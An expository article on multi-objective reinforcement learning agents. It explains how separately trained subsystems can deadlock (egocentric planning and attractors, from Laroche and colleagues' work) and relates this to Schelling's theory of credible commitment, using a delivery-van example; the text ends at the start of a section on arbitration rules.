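# Internal coordination failures and credible commitment in multi-objective AI agents

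## Objectives, subsystems and credible commitments

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and observes the result. Most useful agents have more than one aim. For example, a warehouse robot should work fast without hitting anyone, and a purchasing program should get low prices without driving its suppliers away. Each criterion designers use to score outcomes is an objective, and an agent with two or more objectives is a multi-objective agent. Some of these agents contain separate parts, each of which evaluates actions by only one objective. These parts can fail to coordinate, with one blocking what another proposes or undoing what another has begun.

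Engineers mostly treat coordination failures inside an agent as a performance problem, but they may also be a trust problem. Customers, rivals and other programs that deal with an agent have to judge whether it will do what it says it will, and a promise may be less credible when the agent has competing objectives than when it has only one. Two bodies of research are relevant: multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, and the theory of commitment, which began in the economics of bargaining.

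### A delivery agent with three objectives

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number rating the step, and from many rewards it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. An agent driving a delivery van might receive three rewards after each stretch of road, for speed, cost and safety. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) models this setting as a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, with a list of rewards instead of a single reward.

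Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent needs a way to compare them. The discount factor, written γ, is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and as 8.1 if it is two. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows a given policy afterwards. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the formula

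$$Q_\pi(s_t,a_t)=E\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i \;\Big|\; s_t,a_t\Big]$$

where s is the situation, a the action, r the reward, t the present step and π the policy.

Suppose the van has two routes to its next customer, with these invented rewards:

| | Speed | Cost | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, first stretch | 6 | −2 | −4 |
| Main road, second stretch | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Side streets, first stretch | 2 | −3 | 0 |
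| Side streets, second stretch | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The main road's Q-value for speed is 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. Its Q-values for speed, cost and safety are 15, −2 and −4, while the side streets have 11, −3 and 0. The main road is better on speed and cost but worse on safety, so these values alone don't determine which route is better overall.

Scalarisation settles the choice by combining the scores on several objectives into one number. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which each objective's weight sets how much it counts. With weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for cost and 0.3 for safety, the main road scores 5.9 and the side streets 4.9, so the van takes the main road. If the weights of speed and safety are swapped, the totals become 2.1 and 2.7, and the van takes the side streets.

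### Why designers keep the objectives apart

If an agent's final choice depends on a single number, its designer could use a single number from the start. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended roughly this position in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximising a single reward suffices for intelligence and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in a non-experimental paper, *Scalar reward is not enough*, arguing for keeping a separate score for each objective.

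Part of their case is mathematical. Some reasonable compromises never score highest under any weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. If the sites yield 10 units of the first mineral, 10 of the second, and 4 of each, then for any weights that add up to 1, one of the specialised sites scores at least 5 and the mixed site scores 4. An owner who wants the mixed site, perhaps to keep two clients content, therefore cannot express that preference through weights. Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent a strict ranking of objectives, such as a rule that no gain in speed makes up for a loss of safety.

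There are also practical reasons to keep objectives separate. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its owner's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only observed their combined score has to learn again. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport planner who must trade delay against pollution while the price of pollution credits changes daily. Computing a set of policies once and picking from it each morning takes less computation than planning again every day. Separate scores also let a person see which objective drove a decision. Vamplew and colleagues think that a powerful general system built on a single reward would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

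These are good reasons, but the practical one has a drawback. Being able to reweight the van's objectives overnight helps the owner but may hurt a customer who has relied on the previous weights.

### Where the objectives sit

In the simplest design, one evaluator applies all the criteria. A single process forecasts the traffic, uses that forecast to estimate each route's speed, cost and safety, and picks the route with the highest weighted total.

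Other designs divide the work among subsystems, parts of the agent that each evaluate or propose actions by their own objective. An arbiter, which may be a program or a fixed rule, turns their outputs into one action. Their evaluations can conflict in ways that a single evaluator's would not, because the safety subsystem may have learned from different data than the speed subsystem, or may look further ahead. Vamplew and colleagues draw a similar comparison with biology, noting that organisms evolved several learning systems as well as several objectives. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and they argue that one reward signal could not combine the two.

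An agent may also serve several principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf it acts. The van's owner may care about cost, the customer about speed and the city about safety. The disagreement is then among the principals rather than within the agent. Roijers and colleagues note that specifying a scalarisation is hard when the designer is a committee or a legislature, and they describe a procedure in which the members instead choose from a menu of ready-made policies. A group that works this way may never write down any weights for an outsider to inspect, and it can always return to the menu and choose a different policy.

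Vans of all these designs could drive the same route on a given morning. The differences between the designs matter when someone needs to know what a van will do the next day.

### Schelling's account of commitment

A commitment is a restriction that an agent accepts on its own future actions in order to influence what others do. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic form in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which states it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, and that he then saw it at work in the foreign-aid negotiations of the Marshall Plan.

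His main example is the sale of a house. The buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller this achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now cost him $24,000, and paying even one dollar over $16,000 would leave him worse off than not buying. He can now truthfully say that he won't pay more, and prove it by showing the seller the bet.

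The forfeit has to be larger than the 4,000 the buyer gains at a price of 16,000. With a forfeit of 3,000, he would still agree to almost 17,000. The seller also has to see the bet, or the buyer gives up his freedom to pay more and gets nothing in return. The commitment is also weak if the third party would release the buyer for a modest sum, because the seller could find the third party and pay it.

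Threats and promises are both commitments when they bind. Sometimes a party only threatens to do what it would do anyway, as when a firm says that it will match a competitor's price cut. It is harder to make a credible threat of an act that would hurt the threatener too, such as a long strike over a few cents. Once such a threat has failed, the threatener has no reason left to carry it out, and the other side can foresee this. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little discretion as possible, since both parties will welcome any loophole when the time comes.

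A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, and it is needed whenever the bargain leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Schelling points out that a corporation benefits from being open to lawsuits, because few would lend to a company that no one could sue. Promises also need terms that others can check. For a delivery van, a promise to stay under 30 kilometres an hour and hand over the log is stronger than a promise to drive carefully.

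### A trust game in two steps

The smallest model of a broken promise has two players and two moves. A shop decides whether to hand a fragile parcel to a delivery agent that has promised to drive slowly. If the shop keeps the parcel, both get 0. If it hands the parcel over, both get 1 when the agent drives slowly, but when the agent speeds, the agent gets 2 and the shop loses 1. These numbers come from *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a summary on the wiki edegan.com of the economist David Kreps's chapter *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*; the delivery story is added for illustration.

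We can solve the game by starting at the end. With the parcel on board, the agent gets 2 by speeding and 1 by keeping its promise, so it speeds. The shop foresees this and keeps the parcel, because it would get −1 by handing it over and gets 0 by keeping it. Both end with 0, although each could have had 1. The agent would do better if it could not speed, which is Schelling's paradox again. The promise fails even though neither party is confused or badly informed, because the shop knows the agent will later gain by breaking it.

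Game theorists call the underlying requirement subgame perfection, which Wikipedia's *Game theory* credits to Reinhard Selten in 1965. A plan has to be the best choice from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. Empty threats can go unnoticed at those unreached points. Suppose the van's operator threatens to block an alley if a rival enters it. If the rival stays out, the operator gets 4 and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters, both lose 1 when the van blocks and both get 2 when it makes way. A rival that believes the threat stays out, so the operator never has to act on it, and the threat looks like part of a sound plan. But once the rival is in the alley, the operator gets −1 from blocking and 2 from making way, so subgame perfection rules the threat out.

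A credible commitment is one that others have good reason to expect the agent to carry out. In the trust game, a deposit can supply that reason if the agent forfeits more than 1 for speeding, because speeding then yields 2 minus the deposit, which is less than the 1 from driving slowly. Repetition can also supply it. Suppose the shop hands over a parcel every day until the agent first breaks its promise, and never again after that. Keeping the promise for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), while speeding once is worth 2, so the promise holds if γ is at least 1/2. Keeping it is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 but only about 1.7 at γ = 0.4, where the agent does better by breaking it.

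People are more trustworthy than this arithmetic implies. *The Trust-Building Game* (2025) reports an experiment by Charness and Dufwenberg in which unenforceable promises still changed how participants played, apparently because people try to avoid the guilt of letting others down. One can read guilt as a further objective that penalises promise-breaking, in which case it serves the same purpose as the deposit. An artificial agent would have something comparable only if its designers or its training put it there.

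### Types of commitment

In the trust game, the agent can set up the deposit alone and moves last, so the deposit is enough. Other situations need more elaborate commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) classifies commitments along two dimensions. A unilateral commitment needs only the agent that makes it, while a multilateral one, such as a legal contract, takes effect only when several parties consent. An unconditional commitment fixes an action, while a conditional one makes the action depend on what others do or on some event.

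The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why it matters whether a commitment is conditional. Two delivery firms each decide whether to keep their vans out of a crowded street at rush hour. If both stay out, each gets 1; if both drive in, each gets 0; if only one drives in, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Suppose the first firm binds itself unconditionally to stay out. The second firm then drives in and gets 2. If the first firm instead binds itself to stay out if and only if the second does, the second firm gets 1 by staying out and 0 by driving in, so it stays out.

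Conditional commitments are more powerful but, as Dafoe and colleagues observe, typically much harder for one party to construct, because they bind it to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Schelling had already described a game in which a player needs both a threat and a promise, committing itself to answer either move by the opponent with the opposite of what it would otherwise do. The types of commitment also overlap. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, American states each pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same. Together, these unilateral conditional pledges amount to one multilateral commitment.

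Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish soft commitment devices, which change the payoffs, from hard ones, which remove options. For the van, a deposit is a soft device and a speed limiter that no one can switch off is a hard one.

### The fixed-weight baseline

None of this has yet depended on how many objectives the agent has, and in one important case it never will. Go back to the main road, where weighting the finished Q-values gave 5.9. The agent could have weighted the rewards of each stretch first, which gives 1.4 and 5, and then discounted: 1.4 + 0.9 × 5 is 5.9 again. Roijers and colleagues derive the general rule in one line:

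$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi}=\mathbf{w}\cdot E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbf{r}_{t+k+1}\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{t+k+1})\Big]$$

Here **w** is the list of weights, **r** the list of rewards and **V** the list of expected discounted totals under the policy π. The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary agent with the single reward **w**·**r**. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) cites Skalse and Abate for the same point, that a weighted linear combination has no advantage over a single reward function.

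This equality is a theorem, but applying it to commitment takes a short inference. The equality holds for every policy, including those that keep a promise and those that break it. So an agent with fixed weights, a linear sum, one discount factor and one set of beliefs faces the same temptations as a single-objective agent with the combined reward, and others have exactly as much reason to trust it. Dividing the agent into subsystems doesn't change this if they all share that discount factor and those beliefs, if each computes its Q-values for the policy the whole agent will follow, and if the arbiter adds those Q-values with constant weights.

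Such an agent is also dynamically consistent, meaning that it will still prefer today's plan when the time comes to act. This follows from another standard theorem that Roijers and colleagues restate: a single-objective problem of this kind always has a best policy that depends only on the current situation. But a consistent agent can still be untrustworthy, because in the trust game it may plan from the start to speed and then do so.

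Whether the agent keeps its promise in the trust game depends on how it weights its objectives. Suppose its payoffs are split into speed, cost and safety. Driving slowly scores 2 on speed and 0 on the other two, while speeding scores 7 on speed, 0 on cost and −5 on safety. With the original weights of 0.5 for speed, 0.2 for cost and 0.3 for safety, driving slowly is worth 1 and speeding 2, as before, so the agent breaks its promise. If the weights of speed and safety are swapped, driving slowly is worth 0.6 and speeding −0.4, so the agent keeps its promise even without a deposit. An agent scored on speed alone would compare 2 with 7 and break it. The safety objective therefore makes the promise believable here, provided it has enough weight.

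Having several objectives therefore does not by itself weaken commitment. Trouble needs a departure from the baseline, and there are several candidates:

- The weights may change between promise and performance. A van that made its promise under the safety-heavy weights and drives under the speed-heavy ones will speed.
- Subsystems may have unequal discount factors, so that the agent's priorities shift merely because time passes.
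- Subsystems may hold different beliefs, about the road or about what the van will do next. The sum of their Q-values then need not describe any policy the van will actually follow, and it can produce an attractor, a state in which summed evaluations favour waiting over achieving any subsystem's goal.
- The arbiter may do something other than add. It may let subsystems take turns or vote, or give one of them a veto, the power to block an action that the others favour. This can help as well as harm: a safety veto on speeding would make the van's promise firmer.
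- The scalarisation may be non-linear, in which case the value of a journey is no longer the sum of the values of its stretches.
- Several principals may each have the power to change the agent's instructions. A counterpart who dislikes a commitment can then approach whichever principal will lift it most cheaply, much as the house seller could approach the holder of the bet.
- Outsiders may not know the weights. If the shop puts the probability of the safety-heavy weights at p, handing over the parcel is worth p − (1 − p) to it, and it should do so only if p is above one half. A single-objective agent with a secret reward would pose the same difficulty, so the cause here is secrecy, although more weights do give an outsider more to find out.

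## How separately trained subsystems block each other

The fixed-weight baseline requires every subsystem to compute its Q-values for the policy that the whole agent will follow. Designers often break this condition accidentally, because the most common way of training a subsystem by itself gives it Q-values for the policy it would follow if it alone controlled the agent. When an arbiter adds up these values, the agent may stand still even though each subsystem rates some other action higher.

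### Adding up Q-values

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes the basic architecture. Each subsystem has its own reward function and runs its own learning process. At every step it sends an arbiter a Q-value for each available action. The arbiter adds up the Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

Russell and Zimdars see an advantage here over designs in which subsystems only recommend actions. Suppose the delivery van can take the main road, a ring road or the side streets. Its speed subsystem values these at 10, 9 and 2, and its safety subsystem at 1, 8 and 10. If the subsystems only recommended actions, the arbiter would receive one recommendation for the main road and one for the side streets. An arbiter that has the values can add them, getting 11, 17 and 12, and pick the ring road, which neither subsystem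 would have recommended.

How well this works depends on how each subsystem values the future. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate a Q-value by adding the reward just received to the discounted value of the next situation, which depends on the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action by the subsystem's own estimates, while Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the action the agent actually takes next. According to Russell and Zimdars, when several subsystems share control, those that use Sarsa arrive at a globally optimal policy, while those that use Q-learning produce suboptimal behaviour.

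### A maximum in the wrong place

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what goes wrong with Q-learning. They call it egocentric planning, because each subsystem's values are correct only if that subsystem controls every later move. For subsystem j, the value of action a in situation x is

$$Q_j(x,a)=E\Big[r_j+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_j(x',a')\Big]$$

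where x′ is the next situation and a′ the next action. The arbiter multiplies each subsystem's value by its weight and adds the results:

$$Q_\Sigma(x,a)=E\Big[r+\gamma\sum_j w_j\max_{a'}Q_j(x',a')\Big]$$

An agent can only take one action at a time, so the correct formula adds the subsystems' values for each next action and then takes the maximum. The egocentric formula takes each subsystem's maximum first and then adds them. With positive weights, the sum of the maxima is always at least as large as the maximum of the sums, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for every subsystem.

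Each subsystem's favourite among the van's three roads is worth 10 to it, so the maxima sum to 20, but no single road has a combined score above 17. An egocentric van therefore overrates the junction where it chooses between these roads. There would be no error if both subsystems favoured the ring road. The error is systematic because it inflates the value of a situation exactly when the subsystems disagree about what to do there.

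### Waiting between two goals

The smallest example in the paper has two subsystems and two goals. The agent can go to the first goal, go to the second, or wait. Reaching a goal ends the episode and pays only the subsystem whose goal it is. With both rewards equal to 1 and γ = 0.9, the subsystems arrive at these values:

| | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
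| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each subsystem values waiting at 0.9 because it assumes the agent will reach that subsystem's goal on the next turn. Both assumptions can't be true, but the arbiter still adds the two values. The agent therefore waits, and because its situation stays the same, it keeps waiting forever. It receives no reward, even though neither subsystem ranks waiting first.

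Further training does not correct the error. After each wait, both subsystems update their value for waiting towards 0.9 × 1, because Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Laroche and colleagues restate a theorem that training of this kind converges under certain conditions, but here it converges to the wrong value for waiting.

The trap depends on the goals having similar rewards. For rewards r₁ and r₂, waiting scores higher than heading for either goal when γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). That means γ must be above 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1, and above about 0.91 for rewards of 10 and 1. In the second case, an agent with γ = 0.9 heads for the larger goal, which scores 10, because waiting scores only 9.9.

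The same arithmetic applies to more than two subsystems. If n subsystems each have a goal worth 1 and the agent can reach only one goal, waiting scores nγ and each goal scores 1. The agent therefore freezes when γ exceeds 1/n, which is a half for two subsystems and a tenth for ten. Adding objectives makes the agent more likely to freeze in these cases, but only because the goals exclude one another.

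### Why random tie-breaking does not help

The agent resembles Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose between food and water. The donkey could settle the choice with a coin toss, but Laroche and colleagues point out that this would not help the agent. Its two goals tie at 1, but waiting scores 1.8, so the arbiter selects waiting without needing to break a tie.

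Occasional random moves are a different remedy, and in the two-goal example they would eventually carry the agent to a goal by luck. They do less in a larger space, as another of the paper's examples shows. An agent in a maze stands with a wall to its south and a fruit two steps away to the north, east and west. Each fruit has its own subsystem and pays 1. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is, so going south amounts to waiting. The summed values are

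$$Q_\Sigma(\text{south})=3\gamma^2,\qquad Q_\Sigma(\text{north})=Q_\Sigma(\text{east})=Q_\Sigma(\text{west})=\gamma+2\gamma^3$$

A step north brings the agent closer to one fruit and takes it further from the other two. A step south runs into a wall and leaves the agent where it is. South scores higher than north when 2γ² − 3γ + 1 is negative, which is true for every discount factor γ between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9, south scores 2.43 and the other directions score about 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

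Now suppose a random move takes the agent one step north, next to a fruit. By the same formula, eating the fruit scores 1 + 2γ⁴, or about 2.31, while stepping back scores 3γ², or 2.43, so the agent goes back to the wall. It would need a second random move in the right direction to eat anything.

### When attractors can and cannot occur

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Formally, x is an attractor if

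$$\max_a\sum_j w_j\,Q_j(x,a)\;<\;\gamma\sum_j w_j\max_a Q_j(x,a)$$

The left side is the highest score of any available action, and the right side is the score that staying put for one turn would have. A state is provably an attractor exactly when an egocentric agent would choose to stay there if it could.

The definition applies even if the agent can't stay in place. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues place the agent in a square of four cells surrounded by eight fruits, with no wall to bump into, so it has to move every turn. For γ above 0.5, the highest-scoring moves lead to another of the four cells, where by symmetry the agent faces the same choice, so it keeps moving and never eats. This failure is harder to spot than standing still because the agent looks busy.

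Two theorems in the paper describe when attractors cannot occur. One applies if every subsystem is progressive, meaning that no action is worse for it than losing a turn:

$$Q_j(x,a)\ge\gamma\max_{a'}Q_j(x,a')\quad\text{for every situation and action}$$

Summing this inequality over the subsystems contradicts the definition of an attractor. Some scheduling problems meet the condition. If each subsystem is responsible for one job, working on another job only delays that subsystem's job. Navigation doesn't meet the condition, because a step away from a goal is worse than not moving. The two-goal example doesn't meet it either, because going to the other goal ends the episode and is worth 0, while losing a turn is worth 0.9.

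The other theorem applies to predictable environments in which no reward is negative and the agent can undo every action with another. A discount factor γ of at most 1/(|A| − 1) rules out attractors in these environments, where |A| is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 in a maze where the agent can only stand still by walking into a wall, because at least one direction is blocked wherever it can stand still. Without attractors, the agent is guaranteed to keep making progress towards some goal, but its behaviour may still be far from optimal.

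With a discount factor as low as γ = 1/3, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.00002 of its value, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9. Discounting this steeply also weakens the agent's incentive to keep promises. In the repeated trust game, the hope of future business kept the agent honest only if γ was at least 1/2 from one day to the next. A van that discounts by two thirds at every move, and makes many moves a day, gives tomorrow's business almost no weight. This is an inference from combining two models, but it suggests that the simplest cure for paralysis could make an agent less trustworthy.

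### Three assumptions about the next move

Another remedy is to keep the discount factor unchanged and change what each subsystem assumes about the next action. Laroche and colleagues compare egocentric planning with two alternatives.

Under agnostic planning, each subsystem computes its values as if the agent chose all its later actions at random:

$$Q_j(x,a)=E\Big[r_j+\frac{\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{a'}Q_j(x',a')\Big]$$

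Under empathic planning, which the paper introduces, each subsystem uses the action that the arbiter will choose, written f(x′):

$$Q_j(x,a)=E\big[r_j+\gamma\,Q_j(x',f(x'))\big]$$

Both remove the attractor because they make all the subsystems evaluate the same future. For empathic planning, adding up the equations gives r + γQ_Σ(x′, f(x′)) inside the expectation. The arbiter picks the action with the largest Q_Σ, so the last term is a maximum of sums. The result is the Bellman optimality equation for a single agent, which has only one solution. The earlier version of the paper states that if every subsystem sees the full situation, Sarsa updates that use the arbiter's best action add up to ordinary Q-learning by the agent as a whole.

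In the two-goal example at γ = 0.9, where either goal scores 1, the three methods compare as follows:

| Planning method | Next action that each subsystem assumes | Score for waiting | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Its own favourite | 1.8 | Attractors |
| Agnostic | A random one | 0.86 | Too much caution near danger |
| Empathic | The arbiter's choice | 0.9 | Each subsystem has to predict the arbiter |

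Agnostic planning always converges, but it can converge to poor behaviour. In the paper's bridge example, half of all possible moves lead over the edge. A subsystem that models four moves as random calculates a one in sixteen chance of staying on, so the agent avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely.

Empathic planning has been proven optimal only when every subsystem observes the full situation. Designers often split an agent up so that each subsystem needs only a small part of that information, but a subsystem with partial information cannot compute what the arbiter will choose. It has to estimate the choice, which removes the guarantee of convergence, although Laroche and colleagues never saw training fail to converge in their experiments.

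### The Pac-Boy experiments

They tested the three methods on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze of 76 positions. At the start of each game, each of 75 positions has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fruit. Eating a fruit adds 1 point to the score, and touching one of two randomly moving ghosts subtracts 10. A game ends when the player has eaten all the fruit, or after 300 steps. The best possible average score is 37.5, and random play averages about −80.

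The whole game has about 10²⁸ possible states, far too many to list, but splitting it into subsystems makes it manageable. Each fruit has a subsystem that tracks only the player's position and so has 76 states, and each ghost has one with 76², or 5,776, states. About 39 or 40 subsystems are active at the start of a typical game. Training lasted 50 rounds of 20,000 moves, with 80 test games after every round.

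Egocentric planning with γ = 0.4 played almost perfectly. With γ = 0.9 it did barely better than the weakest comparison program, a simple linear learner. Video showed this agent going straight to the centre of the maze and standing there until a ghost came close, which it then dodged expertly. Agnostic planning scored better but rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic planning came close to the maximum score after only ten rounds, though it too had trouble with the last few fruits. In the earlier version of the paper, standard deep Q-networks, which learn the whole game with a single neural network, stopped improving at about 20 points.

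Without noise in the rewards, a low discount factor thus looks like an adequate fix in this game, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy anyway. With random noise added, however, empathic planning at γ = 0.9 outperformed egocentric planning at γ = 0.4, even when the noise in the empathic planner's rewards had 100 times the variance. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth only about 0.0001 to its subsystem, which is so small compared with noise of standard deviation 0.01 that the agent can no longer detect distant fruit.

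The earlier version also reports that combining egocentric planning for the ghosts with empathic planning for the fruit worked very well, even with a high γ. Ghost subsystems only push the agent away from places, so by themselves they cannot make it stall between two goals. This suggests that a safety subsystem that only aims to avoid harm is less likely to cause this kind of paralysis than a second subsystem with its own destination.

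A smaller experiment shows why designers tolerate egocentric planning. Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the value of positions in a 5 × 5 grid with five fruits, using only 1,000 examples. Some networks learned the length of the shortest route through all the fruits, some the true discounted reward, and some the egocentric sum. If learned perfectly, the egocentric sum would lead to the worst play of the three, but it was the easiest to learn from so few examples because it doesn't require searching through the possible orders of collection. This advantage tended to disappear as γ approached 1 and attractors appeared.

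### What an attractor does to a promise

In none of these experiments has the agent promised anyone anything, so any conclusions about commitment have to be inferred. A van caught between two customers breaks its promise to both and gains nothing, unlike the agent in the trust game, which breaks its promise because it gains by doing so. To foresee the van's failure, the customers would need to know how it computes its values. They couldn't predict it from what the van stands to gain, which is how Schelling's house seller judges the buyer.

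Inspecting the subsystems separately could mislead customers, because each customer would find a subsystem that ranks her delivery above everything else and might be reassured. A rival who understood the design could exploit it by offering the van a second job of equal value in the opposite direction.

Penalties work less well on this agent than on one that plans correctly. Suppose the van must pay a fine if it has delivered neither parcel after ten turns, and a third subsystem tracks costs. This subsystem also computes its values as if it controlled the next move, in which case it would avoid the fine by delivering something. Before the tenth turn, it therefore assigns no cost to waiting. On the tenth turn, waiting scores 1.8 minus the fine, so a fine above 0.8 makes the van deliver one parcel then. A charge above 0.8 for each turn of waiting would make it move at once. A deposit can still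 support a promise by such an agent, but only if the agent would forfeit it soon after the first delay.

### Modular agents that outperform single learners

Other experiments showed that agents made of separate subsystems can do better than agents with a single learner. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to keep four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, near a target of 5. The levels start at 0.5 and fall by 0.004 at every step. The agent moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, so restoring one level means letting the others fall.

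They compared two agents. One was a single deep Q-network rewarded for reducing a combined measure of all four shortfalls. The other was modular, with one network for each need and an arbiter that added up the networks' Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters, a discount factor of 0.5 and 30,000 training steps. Because its networks learned by Q-learning, the modular agent used egocentric planning, the method that made the agent freeze in Pac-Boy.

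One experiment varied the length of the exploration phase, during which learning agents usually begin with many random actions and gradually make fewer. The single network improved as this phase was lengthened, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, with a phase of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the subsystems takes the place of random exploration. When one subsystem takes control, the agent goes somewhere the other subsystems would not have chosen, and they learn from the experience.

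In another experiment, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20 halfway through training, a value neither agent had encountered before. Over 50 runs, the single network's control of the other three levels got worse and did not clearly recover, whereas the modular agent kept them steady. Someone relying on the agent to maintain one of those three levels would have been safer with the modular design.

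This agent's discount factor of 0.5 probably helped keep it from freezing, although that is above the theorem's limit of 1/3 for four actions, and the theorem doesn't cover tasks with negative rewards. The form of the rewards may matter more. Each subsystem's reward is the drop in the square of its shortfall, so one unit of a resource is worth 8 when the shortfall is 4.5 but only 1 when the shortfall is 1. A neglected need becomes more urgent with every step until it outweighs the others. The fruits in Pac-Boy never become more valuable, so a deadlock between them can last. Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the single network best, and their direct comparisons don't include a higher value, where attractors would be more likely.

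*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) is one of the few studies to test the effect of adding objectives, which it did by varying the number of needs an agent had. Modular agents coped well as the number increased, which the study attributes to their built-in exploration and efficient representation of the problem. It measured how well the agents satisfied their needs but did not test whether anyone could rely on what they had announced.

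Decomposition also succeeded on a much larger problem, the full game of Ms. Pac-Man. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split the game's reward and achieved above-human scores. Their subsystems used agnostic planning. According to Laroche and colleagues, avoiding the ghosts tended to outweigh collecting the last few fruits, and the designers compensated by adjusting the scale of the values as fewer fruits remained.

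*Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso, 2018) reports a result that points the other way. Its agent collects some objects and avoids others, with separate Q-values for each type of interaction. The paper warns that adding Q-values may fail when they favour contradictory actions, especially as the number of objects grows. Its system instead divides each Q-value by a factor that grows with the object's distance, and updates only the values for objects the agent has touched. When trained in a fixed layout and tested in random ones, the system reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy, against 70 per cent for an earlier system that added plain Q-values and 50 per cent for a deep Q-network. Because the system makes both changes at once, these figures don't show how much the distance weighting contributed. The weighting resembles a lower discount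 factor in that nearby objects dominate the choice.

### Recent designs with decomposed rewards

Several newer systems keep separate values but use a single controller to choose actions. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains an agent to reach a sequence of goals. A single actor chooses the actions, and a critic evaluates them by summing one value per goal. According to the paper, this sum is exact because rewards add together and the agent can reach each goal independently of the others. Because one actor chooses every action, no subsystem can plan on a next move that another subsystem will prevent.

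Decomposed values can also help people understand an agent. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues build them into a broad class of actor-critic methods so that designers can find out why training failed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits a Q-value by objective and time step to show when the agent expects to collect each kind of reward. All these forecasts are for the policy being examined, so a customer who had one for the delivery van could check whether the van's planned behaviour was consistent with its promise. Egocentric values would not allow this check.

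Some current designs still let the parts compete for control. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot runs several identical learning processes, which respond to whether a neighbour is within collision distance. A fusion mechanism merges their preferred actions into one, so the designers had to choose actions that can be combined. Russell and Zimdars argued against this approach. Merging "turn left" with "turn right" might produce "go straight ahead", which neither process had proposed. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) instead trains the arbiter that combines the candidate actions of several local controllers, and reports a consistent advantage for distributed modular control in navigating around predators.

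## Rules for settling disagreements between subsystems

Subsystems that all forecast the same future correctly can still disagree about what to do, because each scores the outcome by its own objective. Much then depends on the arbiter's rule, as the delivery van's choice between three roads shows. The van's subsystems value the roads as before:

| | Main road | Ring road | Side streets |
|---|---|---|---|
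| Speed | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Safety | 1 | 8 | 10 |

The van takes the ring road if the values are added, but it takes the main road or the side streets under other common rules. To predict what the van will do, a customer therefore has to know the rule as well as the objectives.

### Adding weighted values

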